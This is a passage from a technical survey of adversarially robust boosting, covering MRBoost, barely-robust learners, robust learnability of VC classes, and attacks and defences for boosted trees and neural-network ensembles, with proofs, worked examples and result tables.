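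Ordinary boosting has no control over how many members switch their answers at a perturbed input, because the weak learner trains only on the unperturbed inputs. The quantity to raise is the robust margin, which for two labels is

$$\min_{\delta\in S}\;y\,f(x+\delta),$$

where $S$ is the set of permitted perturbations. The vote withstands every permitted attack on an example exactly when this number is positive. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting*, look for the vote with the largest minimum robust margin, which is the smallest robust margin of any training example.

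### Two versions of weak learning

AdaBoost's guarantee assumes that the weak learner beats random guessing under every weighting of the examples. A guarantee for robust margins needs a similar assumption about perturbed inputs, and there are two ways to state it.

Abernethy, Awasthi and Kale (2021), in *A Multiclass Boosting Framework for Achieving Fast and Provable Adversarial Robustness*, keep the weights on the examples and make the test stricter. With two labels, a member gets credit for an example only if it is right at every permitted perturbation. For any weights $D$, the weak learner has to return a member $h$ with

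$$\sum_{i:\;h(x_i+\delta)=y_i\text{ for all }\delta\in S}D(i)\;\ge\;\frac{1+\tau}{2},$$

where $\tau>0$ is the edge. If such a weak learner exists, some weighted vote classifies every training example correctly at every perturbation. The proof reduces the problem to ordinary boosting by counting a member as wrong on an example whenever some perturbation makes it err. Boosting then finds a vote in which, for each example, members with more than half of the vote are right at every perturbation. These members outvote the rest wherever the attacker moves the input.

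With more than two labels, Abernethy and colleagues put the weights on pairs of an example and a wrong label. A member gains the pair's weight if it classifies every perturbation of the example correctly, and loses it if some perturbation makes it predict that wrong label. Checking this for ten classes takes nine searches per example, so they also give a stricter condition that needs only one search, for a perturbation that causes any wrong prediction.

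Zhang and colleagues put the weights on the perturbations as well. Each weight belongs to a combination of an example, a wrong label $y'$ and a perturbation $\delta$. For any such weights $P$, some member has to satisfy

$$\Pr_P[h(x+\delta)=y]\;\ge\;\Pr_P[h(x+\delta)=y']+\tau .$$

With two labels, this means the member correctly classifies a weighted fraction $(1+\tau)/2$ of the perturbed copies, though it may misclassify at least one perturbation of every example.

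This condition is sufficient because the game between weights and votes works as before, with each perturbed copy as a separate example. It is also necessary. If some vote has a robust margin of at least $\tau$ on every example, the members' edges average at least $\tau$ under any weighting of the copies, so at least one member has an edge that large. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no boosting framework can guarantee perfect robust accuracy on the training set under a milder condition, but their proof covers only frameworks that return a weighted vote of the members.

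### One example, three perturbations

One training example is enough to show that the two conditions differ. Suppose the attacker can choose among three perturbations of the example, and the weak learner can return three classifiers, each of which misclassifies a different one.

| | Perturbation a | Perturbation b | Perturbation c | Right at all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | wrong | right | right | no |
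| Member 2 | right | wrong | right | no |
| Member 3 | right | right | wrong | no |
| Margin of the equal vote | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | yes |

No member is robust on this example, so every member has a weighted error of 1 under the first condition, which therefore fails. The second condition holds with $\tau=1/3$. However the weight is spread over the three perturbations, the lightest one has at most a third of it, and the member that errs there is right on the rest, which is at least two thirds. The majority vote is right at all three perturbations, with a minimum robust margin of 1/3.

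Zhang and colleagues prove the same point with a continuous set of perturbations. Their one example is at 0 with label 1, and the attacker can move it anywhere between −1 and 1. Each member predicts 1 except on an interval of length 0.1, so the attacker can fool any single member. But if 20 members have intervals that together cover the range, at most two are wrong at any point. The vote is then at least 18 to 2, which gives a robust margin of 0.8.

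The reverse separation is impossible. If a member is right at every perturbation of examples carrying more than half the weight, it is also right on more than half the perturbed copies by weight, however each example's weight is divided among its perturbations. The second condition is therefore a strictly weaker requirement on the members, but it makes training harder because the procedure has to handle weights over a usually infinite set of copies.

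### The MRBoost algorithm

MRBoost, the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues, applies exponential weights to these copies. It has a fixed step size $\eta$ and runs for $T$ rounds:

1. At the start, every combination of example, wrong label and perturbation has the same weight.
2. The weak learner returns the member with the lowest weighted loss. The loss on a combination is $1$ if the member answers with the wrong label $y'$ at the perturbed input, $-1$ if it answers correctly, and $0$ if it gives some other wrong label.
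3. MRBoost multiplies each combination's weight by $e^{\eta}$, $e^{-\eta}$ or $1$ respectively, and rescales the weights so that they sum to 1.
4. After $T$ rounds, all members get an equal vote.

Written out over all rounds, with $\ell_j$ for the loss of member $j$, the weights are

$$P_t(x,y,y',\delta)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\eta\sum_{j<t}\ell_j(x+\delta,y,y')\Big).$$

Weight moves between examples, as in AdaBoost, and within each example towards the perturbations that earlier ensemble members misclassified.

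With two labels and no perturbation allowed, the algorithm reduces to AdaBoost with a constant vote $\eta$ of at most $1/(2\sqrt T)$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. For 25 rounds, $\eta$ is at most 0.1, so each miss multiplies an example's weight by at most $e^{0.2}\approx1.22$ relative to correctly classified examples. In standard AdaBoost, a miss by a member with an error of 0.3 multiplies the weight by 7/3.

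On the three perturbations, a 25-round run of MRBoost begins as follows.

| Round | Weight on a | Weight on b | Weight on c | Member returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.379 | 0.310 | 0.310 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.355 | 0.355 | 0.290 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1 |

Ties go to the lowest-numbered member. After 24 rounds each member has eight votes and the robust margin is 1/3. AdaBoost would also approach 1/3 on these copies, but more slowly, because the copies form the same problem as the three examples and three classifiers whose weights cycle.

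Zhang and colleagues bound how far MRBoost's minimum robust margin can fall short of the best possible one. With $n$ examples and $K$ classes, the shortfall after $T$ rounds is at most

$$\xi(T)=\frac{3\,\big|\ln\!\big(nK\,\mathrm{Vol}(S)\big)\big|}{\sqrt T},$$

where $\mathrm{Vol}(S)$ is the volume of the permitted region. For a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ in $d$ dimensions, this is of order $d\ln(nK/\varepsilon)/\sqrt T$, so an input with twice as many dimensions needs about four times as many rounds. Take 50,000 small colour images with 3,072 pixel values each, ten classes, and $\varepsilon=8/255$. The bound then guarantees a shortfall below 0.1 only after about 65 billion rounds. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues ran five.

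The theorem needs another assumption. Suppose the perturbations run from −1 to 1, and one member is wrong only at exactly 0, a second only below −0.5 and a third only above 0.5. Giving the three equal votes yields a robust margin of 1/3. But a single point has no volume, so MRBoost never puts any weight on 0. The first member therefore always has a weighted error of zero, MRBoost selects it in every round, and the final vote is wrong at 0 no matter how many rounds MRBoost runs.

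The standard analysis of exponential weights gives a bound that avoids this problem. Let $v$ be the share of the starting weight on the combinations that end up with the smallest margin. The shortfall is at most $(2\ln(1/v)+\tfrac14)/\sqrt T$. The dimension $d$ enters through $v$. A harmful region half as wide as the permitted region in every direction fills $2^{-d}$ of the permitted region's volume, so $\ln(1/v)$ grows in proportion to $d$. For the images above, a harmful region of this size would still require about 1.8 billion rounds.

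### What the practical versions keep

Neither paper trains neural networks with the algorithm that its theorem covers. The practical MRBoost draws its training examples uniformly, so examples that earlier networks misclassified are not drawn more often. For each example, it uses PGD to search for a single perturbation that gives a high loss on the sum of all the networks so far, including the one in training, and trains the new network on the perturbed input. The earlier networks affect the new one only by influencing the choice of perturbation and, in one variant, by supplying its starting parameters. This procedure is closer to adversarial training against an ensemble than to reweighting.

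Abernethy and colleagues make a different simplification. Their practical algorithm trains each new network so that the sum of all networks has a low loss under attack, which gives examples with low scores the most influence. To save memory, it stores the earlier networks' outputs only at the unperturbed inputs, so the attack during training acts only on the new network. If the earlier networks classify an example correctly and confidently when it is clean but wrongly under attack, its stored score is high and it gets little emphasis, as happens with ordinary voting margins.

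### Learners that are robust on few inputs

With two labels, the condition of Abernethy and colleagues requires members that are robust on more than half of the weight. Blum, Montasser and colleagues (2022) prove in *Boosting Barely Robust Learners* that a learner can be boosted to high robust accuracy even if its classifiers are robust on only a share $\beta$ of inputs, perhaps 10 percent. The classifiers must make few mistakes on unperturbed inputs, and their robustness must hold for a larger set of perturbations than the attacker can use. If the attacker can move an input by up to $r$, the classifier's answer must stay the same within $2r$ for a share $\beta$ of inputs.

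The radius doubles because only the attacked input $z$ is available at test time, not the original $x$. Blum and colleagues turn each classifier $h$ into a selective classifier that answers at $z$ only if $h$ gives the same label at every point within $r$ of $z$, and otherwise abstains. The original $x$ is one of those points, so any answer equals $h(x)$. An attacker can therefore force the selective classifier to abstain but can't change its answer. If $h$ is constant within $2r$ of $x$, the attacker can't force it to abstain, because every point within $r$ of $z$ is within $2r$ of $x$.

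The algorithm, β-RoBoost, works like this:

1. Train a first classifier on a sample of examples.
2. Draw new examples and keep only those on which an attacker could force every earlier selective classifier to abstain.
3. Train the next classifier on the examples kept, and return to step 2.
4. After $\ln(2/\varepsilon)/\beta$ rounds, stop. At test time, go through the selective classifiers in order and use the first answer.

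Each round handles at least a fraction $\beta$ of the remaining inputs, so at most $(1-\beta)^t$ of the inputs are left after $t$ rounds. For $\beta=0.1$ and a target robust error of $\varepsilon=0.1$, the algorithm runs for 30 rounds and leaves at most 4.2 percent. The classifiers' mistakes on unperturbed inputs add at most 5 percentage points if each classifier's error is at most $\beta\varepsilon/2$, here 0.5 percent. Blum and colleagues relax this limit to $\beta/6$, here 1.7 percent, for any target robust error by using β-RoBoost as the weak learner inside an ordinary boosting algorithm.

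Unlike AdaBoost, which reweights examples, this filter permanently removes an example once a classifier has handled it. It also ignores labels. If a classifier gives the same wrong answer throughout the region around an example, β-RoBoost drops the example and the mistake is permanent, whereas AdaBoost would raise the example's weight. Because the filter ignores labels, a wrong label does not keep an example in the training set round after round. Blum and colleagues use this property in a second algorithm, which labels new data with a first classifier and then boosts without more true labels. This algorithm needs a learner that tolerates a few wrong labels. Because one classifier decides each prediction, the final rule has no voting margin.

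Robustness within the original radius is not enough for boosting when $\beta$ is one half or less. Blum and colleagues show this with pairs of points, one positive and one negative, that an attacker can move to a shared point between them. Only one point of each pair ever occurs in the data. A classifier that labels the original points correctly and flips a coin for each shared point makes no mistakes on unperturbed inputs and is robust on half of them on average. But it has learned nothing about the shared points, and no algorithm can learn this class to a robust error below one half. When $\beta$ is above one half, ordinary boosting works with the original radius, in line with the result of Abernethy and colleagues.

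Blum and colleagues also prove a converse. From any two-label learner with a robust error of $\varepsilon<1/4$ at radius $r$, they construct one that is robust at radius $2r$ on a share $(1-\varepsilon)/2$ of inputs. The larger radius is therefore necessary as well as sufficient. The condition is still hard for neural networks to meet, since the learner has to keep its share $\beta$ in every round, on the inputs that all earlier classifiers failed to handle. Deciding whether to abstain also requires checking every point within $r$ of the input, which an attack such as PGD can't do with certainty.

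### Robust learning with and without boosting

The results so far concern training examples or assume a learner that is already partly robust. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, asked which classes of classifiers allow low robust error on new examples. The natural method is robust empirical risk minimisation, which returns the classifier from the class that errs under attack on the fewest training examples. Adversarial training approximates this method.

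This method can fail even for a class of VC dimension 1. One example uses several points whose permitted regions do not overlap. For each subset of these points, the class contains one classifier that answers $+1$ everywhere except at a single perturbation of each point in the subset, and no two classifiers share such an exception. The VC dimension is at most 1, because no input is an exception for two classifiers. Yet for every subset, some classifier is vulnerable on exactly those points, so robustness at the points in a sample does not imply robustness at any other point. Building on this, Montasser and colleagues proved that for every sample size there is a class of VC dimension at most 1 on which any method that returns a member of the class has a robust error above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

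A majority vote solves the problem, as it did for the three perturbations. At any input at most one classifier in the class is wrong, so the majority vote of any three classifiers is right everywhere. Montasser and colleagues used boosting to build such votes and proved that every class of finite VC dimension is robustly learnable this way, whatever the perturbations. But the number of examples their method used grew with $d\cdot d^*$, up to logarithms, where $d$ is the VC dimension and $d^*$ the dual VC dimension. The dual VC dimension is the size of the largest set of classifiers whose outputs take every possible combination of labels as the input varies. It can be as large as $2^{d+1}-1$, which is 2,047 for $d=10$.

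The same three researchers also studied how to learn robustly using an ordinary learner with no built-in protection against perturbations. In *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* (2020), they show that on the order of $\ln^2 k$ calls to such a learner are enough if each input has at most $k$ perturbations, and that on the order of $\ln k$ calls are sometimes unavoidable. For images, this brings back the dependence on dimension, because $\ln k$ grows with the number of pixel values. If each of 3,072 pixel values can take 17 levels, $\ln k$ is about 8,700.

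Two 2026 papers replaced boosting with bagging and so removed the factor $d^*$ from the number of examples needed. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, runs robust empirical risk minimisation on random resamples of the training set and takes a majority vote. If some classifier in the class has zero robust error, the vote's robust error on new examples is of order $d/n$, plus the usual confidence term. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved the same rate using random subsets that include each training example with probability one half.

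The short proof shows why resampling works here. It considers the vote over all subsets and leaves out each training example in turn. Let $q$ be the number of examples that, each left out on its own, the resulting vote gets wrong at some perturbation.

1. A classifier trained on a subset that contains an example is right at all its perturbations. Errors on the example can therefore come only from the half of the subsets that omit it. Since the vote is wrong, at least half of those err, which is a quarter of all subsets.
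2. It follows that at least a sixteenth of the subsets produce classifiers that err on $q/5$ or more of the $q$ examples.
3. By Sauer's lemma, the class can produce at most $(eq/d)^d$ different patterns of errors on these examples. Some pattern with at least $q/5$ errors must therefore come from at least a share $1/(16(eq/d)^d)$ of the subsets.
4. Every subset behind this pattern has to omit all the examples on which the pattern has errors, and at most a share $2^{-q/5}$ of subsets do that. Hence $2^{q/5}\le16(eq/d)^d$, which is impossible once $q$ exceeds $60d$.

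Up to constants, this matches the best possible rate for learning without an attacker, so robustness requires no extra examples in the worst case over distributions. It can still require more for a particular distribution. Montasser and colleagues cite a result by Schmidt and others on two bell-shaped clouds in $d$ dimensions, where ordinary learning needs a constant number of examples and robust learning needs at least on the order of $\sqrt d/\ln d$.

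The amount of computation still scales with $d^*$. Montasser's method needs on the order of $d^*$ training runs, and he constructed classes on which fewer than $d^*$ runs leave a robust error above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, regardless of the number of examples. Three runs are enough when no attacker perturbs the inputs.

Montasser still uses boosting when no classifier in the class is right at every perturbation. His algorithm finds the largest subset of the training set on which some classifier makes no errors under attack. It then boosts on that subset, using the bagging method as the weak learner and giving each round's classifier an equal vote. The resulting bound on the excess robust error is about $\ln n$ times the optimum. Hanneke and Shaeiri reach the optimum without boosting, by using held-out examples to choose the share of the vote needed for a positive answer.

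## Boosted trees and neural networks tested under attack

Most boosting in practice uses decision trees, which PGD cannot attack because they have no gradient to follow. A tree's output stays the same until a feature crosses a threshold, then jumps. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016) used a method that doesn't need gradients to find the smallest input change that fools a tree ensemble. They also tried to harden boosted trees by adding successful attacks to the training data in every round.

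### How little it takes to fool boosted trees

Moving a feature's value between two neighbouring thresholds doesn't change the model's output, so the search only has to decide which threshold tests to flip. Kantchelian and colleagues write this as a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. The program has one variable for the outcome of each test and one for each leaf. The constraints keep the tests consistent (a value below 0.3 is also below 0.5), allow one leaf per tree, and require the chosen leaf values to add up to the wrong sign. A standard solver then looks for the solution closest to the original input.

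Nobody knows an efficient method for the worst case, because even finding an input that a tree ensemble labels positive is NP-complete. Kantchelian and colleagues prove this by turning a logical formula into an ensemble with one tree per clause. Each tree returns 1 if its clause holds and minus the number of clauses if it fails, so the sum is positive only when every clause holds. The solver is still fast enough for ordinary ensembles, and it handled 1,000 boosted trees of depth four.

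Kantchelian and colleagues tested models that tell handwritten 2s from 6s. They took 100 test images that all the models classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to each image that would fool each model. They measured the change by the number of pixels changed, the total change, the Euclidean distance and the largest change to any one pixel. Boosted trees and random forests were the easiest to fool on all four measures, although their test errors were only 0.25 and 0.20 percent. Two linear classifiers with errors of 1.5 percent were harder to fool.

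Kantchelian and colleagues could not use their solver on the small neural network or the support vector machine, so they used approximate attacks, which may have missed smaller changes and made these two models look more robust than they are. The trees also did worse than the linear models, which the solver could handle, so that gap is not an artefact of the attack method. Random forests share the trees' weakness but do not reweight examples, so reweighting can't be its main cause.

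One cause is that ordinary boosted trees often put their thresholds very close to 0 or 1. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) point out in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* that more than 80 percent of the pixels in these images are exactly 0 or 1. A barely visible change to a black pixel then changes the result of the test. Ordinary training doesn't avoid such thresholds because they separate the unperturbed images well.

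### Adding perturbed copies in every round

Kantchelian and colleagues call their defence adversarial boosting. Before each round, a fast greedy search looks for a copy of each of the 11,876 training images, with at most 28 changed pixels, that the current ensemble scores as badly as possible. Twenty-eight pixels is the length of the image's diagonal, too few to turn a 2 into a 6. The search changes one pixel at a time, always the one that lowers the score most. The next tree trains on the original images and the copies, which keep their correct labels. Over 1,000 rounds, the ensemble trains on more than 11 million perturbed copies, but never on more than 24,000 images at once.

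Training on perturbed copies of examples extends boosting's usual emphasis to inputs that an attacker might produce. In gradient boosting, the examples with the lowest scores have the most influence on the next tree, and each copy scores at least as low as its original. An image that the ensemble classifies confidently therefore regains influence through its copy if changing a few pixels can fool the ensemble.

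The hardened trees were the most robust model in the comparison, ahead of the support vector machine, when robustness was measured by the number of pixels an attacker has to change. They misclassified one fewer test image than the original boosted trees, for an error of 0.20 percent, but needed a depth of six instead of four. On the other three measures, they were easier to fool than the original trees. The gain in pixels is also uncertain because the solver had not finished with the hardened trees after a day. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore reported the best attack it found within an hour, and smaller ones may exist.

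The result was probably mixed because the trees trained only on copies made by changing 28 pixels by any amount, which is very different from an attack that changes all 784 pixels slightly. Andriushchenko and Hein ran the same procedure with copies in which the change to each pixel was limited, and tested against the same kind of attack. On the digits 2 and 6, with a limit of 0.3, the robust test error (the share of test inputs that the ensemble misclassifies either as they are or after some permitted perturbation) fell from 89.6 to 15.1 percent. It also fell on six of their seven other data sets. Adding copies helps mainly against the kind of attack that produced them.

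### Splits chosen for the worst case

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, changed how the tree picks its splits instead of adding examples. When a tree splits a feature at a threshold, an attacker can push any example within $\varepsilon$ of the threshold to the other side. In their illustration with ten points, a horizontal split classifies eight correctly, but all ten lie so close to it that an attacker can cause every one to be misclassified. A vertical split classifies seven correctly, and no permitted attack reduces that number.

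Finding the exact worst case for a split would require checking every combination of examples an attacker could push across the threshold, and that number doubles with each additional example near it. Chen and colleagues check only four cases: no attack, all nearby examples pushed left, all pushed right, and each pushed to the side where it doesn't belong. They then choose the split with the best result in the worst of the four.

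In *TREANT*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2019) tested both defences against a different kind of attacker, who has a budget and a list of allowed changes. On data about credit-card defaults, for example, the attacker can make a recent payment delay look one month shorter, lower a bill by 4,000 Taiwan dollars or raise the credit limit by 20,000. Each change uses 10 units of the budget. They tried every attack that could make a difference, so their results are for the true worst case. They report the ROC AUC, which is the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

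| Data set | Attacker's budget | Boosting with perturbed copies | Splits of Chen and colleagues | Treant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 30 | 0.902 | 0.883 | 0.897 |
| Census income | 120 | 0.793 | 0.528 | 0.887 |
| Wine quality | 20 | 0.824 | 0.795 | 0.821 |
| Wine quality | 120 | 0.732 | 0.544 | 0.801 |
| Credit default | 10 | 0.749 | 0.748 | 0.765 |
| Credit default | 60 | 0.622 | 0.613 | 0.744 |

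In every row, the models trained against an attacker with the same budget as the test attacker. Boosting with perturbed copies still lost much of its quality at the largest budgets. Its accuracy on the credit data fell to 77.7 percent, while predicting no default for everyone would give 78 percent.

Weak attacks during training do not explain the loss, since Calzavara and colleagues made the copies with their exhaustive search instead of the greedy one. They suggest two other reasons. Each round's copies are the worst ones for the ensemble at that point, and the finished ensemble may have different weak points. Training also minimises the average loss over originals and copies, which can be low even when the worst-case loss is high.

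Their own method, Treant, builds each tree to minimise the loss under the worst attack, with constraints that stop later splits from giving the attacker new options. In an example with seven training points, the first split has a worst-case loss of 3.7. Splitting one side again without the constraints would lower the loss to 2.5 if the attack stayed the same, but the attacker can now do better by leaving one point unchanged, which raises the worst-case loss to 3.75. With the constraints, the second split lowers the worst-case loss to 3. Chen and colleagues' method has no such protection, which may be why it did worst here.

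Treant's trees form a random forest, and ordinary random forests also withstood these attacks better than ordinary boosted trees did, so part of Treant's lead may not come from its splits. The ranking of the other two methods depends on the attacker. When Andriushchenko and Hein tested against perturbations with the same limit on every feature, the splits of Chen and colleagues gave a lower robust test error than training on perturbed copies did on six of eight data sets.

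### Computing the worst case exactly for stumps

For decision stumps there is no need to guess at the worst case. Each stump tests one feature, and a limit of $\varepsilon$ per feature lets the attacker change every feature independently. Let $F_k$ be the sum of all stumps that test feature $k$. Andriushchenko and Hein's method rests on the identity

$$\min_{|\delta_k|\le\varepsilon\text{ for all }k}\,yF(x+\delta)\;=\;\sum_k\;\min_{|\delta_k|\le\varepsilon}\,y\,F_k(x_k+\delta_k).$$

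Each term on the right involves a single number, and $F_k$ is constant between thresholds, so it is enough to check each piece the attacker can reach.

Suppose a positive example has the values 0.5 and 0.6 on two features. Stump A outputs $+0.4$ if the first feature is at least 0.45 and $-0.4$ otherwise. Stump B outputs $+0.3$ if the first feature is below 0.55 and $-0.3$ otherwise. Stump C outputs $+0.5$ if the second feature is at least 0.45. All three classify the unperturbed example correctly, so its score is $0.4+0.3+0.5=1.2$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the attacker can move the first feature anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6.

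| First feature | Stump A | Stump B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 to 0.45 | −0.4 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| 0.55 to 0.60 | +0.4 | −0.3 | +0.1 |

The lowest sum is $-0.1$. The second feature cannot drop below 0.5, so stump C always outputs $+0.5$, and the lowest possible score is $-0.1 + 0.5 = 0.4$. No permitted perturbation can make the ensemble misclassify this example. The example's ordinary margin is 1 and its robust margin is 1/3.

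Training uses the same calculation. For each feature and candidate threshold, the algorithm finds the two outputs of a new stump that minimise the total exponential loss over the training set, with every example at its worst permitted perturbation. This problem is convex, so a numerical search finds the best pair. Each candidate threshold lies just over $\varepsilon$ away from a training value, so the attacker can't push that example across it.

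A tree can test several features, so the worst case no longer splits into separate terms, and calculating it exactly is NP-hard. Andriushchenko and Hein instead let the attacker choose the worst reachable leaf in each tree separately and add up the results. The sum may be too pessimistic but never too optimistic. For the three stumps above it is $-0.4-0.3+0.5=-0.2$, so the attack looks possible even though it would fail, because no value of the first feature makes both A and B wrong.

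In the exponential loss, a sum of scores becomes a product, so the existing trees affect the training of the next one only through a weight on each example:

$$w_i=\exp\Big(-\sum_t\min_{\delta}\,y_i f_t(x_i+\delta)\Big).$$

This is AdaBoost's weight with the score replaced by a lower bound on the score under attack. The example above would have a raw weight of $e^{-1.2}\approx0.30$ in ordinary boosting and $e^{0.2}\approx1.22$ here, as if the ensemble had misclassified it. Of the methods tested on trees or networks, this is the closest to AdaBoost adapted to focus on vulnerable examples. After growing each tree, the algorithm prunes it so that the upper bound on the robust training loss falls in every round.

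The table gives the test error followed by the robust test error, both in percent. The trees have a depth of at most four, and their robust errors come from the solver-based method of Kantchelian and colleagues.

| Data set (limit per feature) | Ordinary stumps | Robust stumps | Ordinary trees | Trees with perturbed copies | Robust trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (0.3) | 2.9 / 98.5 | 5.1 / 10.9 | 0.7 / 81.0 | 0.0 / 27.0 | 0.7 / 6.6 |
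| Diabetes (0.05) | 24.7 / 54.5 | 27.3 / 31.8 | 22.7 / 55.2 | 26.6 / 46.8 | 27.3 / 35.7 |
| Digits 2 and 6 (0.3) | 1.7 / 99.9 | 3.0 / 9.2 | 0.4 / 89.6 | 2.3 / 15.1 | 0.7 / 3.8 |
| Sandals and sneakers (0.1) | 2.4 / 100 | 5.7 / 10.8 | 1.7 / 99.8 | 5.5 / 14.1 | 3.6 / 8.0 |
| Two road signs (8/255) | 1.1 / 9.9 | 2.0 / 6.7 | 0.9 / 6.0 | 1.0 / 8.4 | 2.6 / 4.7 |

An attacker could fool the ordinary stumps on almost every picture of a 2 or a 6, but the robust stumps on only about one in eleven. Robust training usually added one to three points of ordinary test error, and its running time grows with the square of the number of examples. Stumps trained on the pessimistic sum instead of the exact calculation had almost the same robust errors, 9.1 percent on the digits, and trained about four times faster.

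On the digits, the robust trees put nearly all their thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7, where changing a black or white pixel by 0.3 cannot cross them. Training with perturbed copies made trees much more robust than ordinary trees, but they still put many thresholds close to 0 or 1.

The approach does less well on harder images. Andriushchenko and Hein extended it to ten classes by training one ensemble per class against the rest. The robust test error was 12.5 percent on all ten handwritten digits with a limit of 0.3, and 74.7 percent on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with a limit of 8/255. The guaranteed robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was therefore about 25 percent, compared with 32 percent for the best network with a similar guarantee at the time. Networks without guarantees did much better against the attacks researchers tried on them.

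### Training neural networks in stages

In Abernethy and colleagues' method, each round adds one network $f_w$, weighted by $\beta$, to the sum $f^{(t-1)}$ of the earlier ones. The new network is trained to keep the sum's loss low even under the worst perturbation. The method uses PGD to search for that perturbation, and each PGD step has to run all the earlier networks as well as the new one. In the fifth round, each step would run five networks.

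This is why the practical algorithm stores the earlier networks' outputs on the clean images, which for CIFAR-10 are ten numbers per image:

$$\min_{\beta,\,w}\;\frac1n\sum_i\;\max_{\delta\in S}\;L\big(f^{(t-1)}(x_i)+\beta f_w(x_i+\delta),\;y_i\big).$$

Without this shortcut, the first term would be $f^{(t-1)}(x_i+\delta)$. The stored outputs also determine how much emphasis each image gets. Under cross-entropy, the size of the gradient with respect to the correct label's score is one minus the probability that the summed outputs give that label. If the earlier networks give the correct label of a clean image a probability of 0.99, the image starts the round with a gradient of size 0.01, compared with 0.9 for an image whose correct label has a probability of 0.1.

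Each new network starts from the parameters of the previous one and trains for twice as long, so five rounds take 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 passes through the training data. The learning rate jumps back up at the start of each round, which pushes the new network away from the old one and makes the ensemble more diverse.

Abernethy and colleagues compared ensembles of five small networks with a larger network trained by ordinary adversarial training. The number in each network's name is its number of layers. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, against PGD with 20 steps and ten random starts.

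| Model | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-110 | 69 | 63.4 | 46 | 28.9 |
| Five ResNet-20s | 69.2 | 62.7 | 45.6 | 27.4 |
| Five ResNet-32s | 70.1 | 64.6 | 47.4 | 29.7 |

At 8/255, the five ResNet-32s beat the single ResNet-110 by 1.4 points, or about 140 of the 10,000 test images, but they have 160 layers in total. The five ResNet-20s, with 100 layers in total, did slightly worse than the ResNet-110 at three of the four limits. Robust accuracy thus roughly follows total size, and the table gives little evidence that boosting adds anything beyond that. The ensembles' clearer advantage was that they trained in a fraction of the time.

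### Five rounds of MRBoost

In 2022, Zhang and colleagues ran a fuller comparison on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with ResNet-18 networks as members. They reimplemented the method of Abernethy and colleagues without the shortcut, so that PGD attacked the whole sum, and gave every member an equal vote. The table shows clean accuracy and robust accuracy against 20-step PGD, in percent.

| Round | MRBoost, clean | MRBoost, robust | Earlier method, clean | Earlier method, robust |
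|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.34 | 51.92 | 82.18 | 50.97 |
| 2 | 84.97 | 52.97 | 85.60 | 50.13 |
| 3 | 85.28 | 53.62 | 84.59 | 51.77 |
| 4 | 85.99 | 54.26 | 84.21 | 52.79 |
| 5 | 86.16 | 54.42 | 82.78 | 53.28 |

A ResNet-152, which has slightly more parameters than five ResNet-18s, reached 52.32 percent accuracy under attack after ordinary adversarial training. Five ResNet-18s trained together as one wide network reached 51.73 percent. MRBoost beat a large network by about two points and was also more accurate on clean images.

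Most of its lead over the earlier method was there before any boosting took place. After one round, when each "ensemble" is a single network, MRBoost was already ahead by 0.95 points, and after five rounds by 1.14. The early lead comes from its loss function. Ordinary cross-entropy rewards a network for scoring the right label $y$ above the others. Zhang and colleagues add a second cross-entropy term for each wrong label $y'$, computed on the scores with their signs reversed:

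$$L(g,y)+L(-g,y').$$

The second term is small when the wrong label has the lowest score, so training pushes the scores of the right and wrong labels further apart. This loss alone raised the robust accuracy of a single ResNet-18 from 50.95 to 51.86 percent. The large single networks in the comparison used ordinary cross-entropy, so the loss probably accounts for some of MRBoost's lead over them.

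The practical version of MRBoost draws its training images uniformly, so the remaining gain of 2.5 points over five rounds is not evidence for weighting examples either. Zhang and colleagues had designed a sampler that draws images and perturbations with exponential weights, as in the theory, but replaced it because it was too slow.

One of Zhang and colleagues' side experiments comes closer to testing the effect of weights. The new network can train on its own loss, so the earlier networks influence only the choice of perturbation. Or it can train on the loss of the whole ensemble, which gives more weight to images that the earlier networks handle badly. They tried both, with each loss function and two ways of setting the new network's starting parameters. These are the robust accuracies after five rounds.

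| Loss function | Starting parameters | New network's own loss | Whole ensemble's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | random | 51.99 | 52.92 |
| Cross-entropy | previous network's | 52.52 | 53.28 |
| With the second term | random | 54.13 | 54.01 |
| With the second term | previous network's | 54.42 | 54.00 |

The whole-ensemble loss improved results by 0.8 to 0.9 points with cross-entropy and worsened them by 0.1 to 0.4 points with the other loss. Emphasizing badly handled images therefore had no consistent benefit, and all four differences are small enough that another random seed might change them.

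Focusing too heavily on the worst case can also reduce accuracy. In one variant, training used only the wrong label that was hardest for the current ensemble, together with its worst perturbation. A single network trained this way had 44.5 percent robust accuracy and 69 percent accuracy on clean images, compared with 50.8 percent and 82 percent when the wrong label was chosen at random.

### Ensembles without boosting

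A comparison with five networks trained separately and then averaged is missing. If that also gains two or three points, the boosting rounds add nothing. Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020) ran experiments of this kind with three networks in *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*. Each network had its own random start and trained alone, without boosting or extra weight on examples the other networks misclassified.

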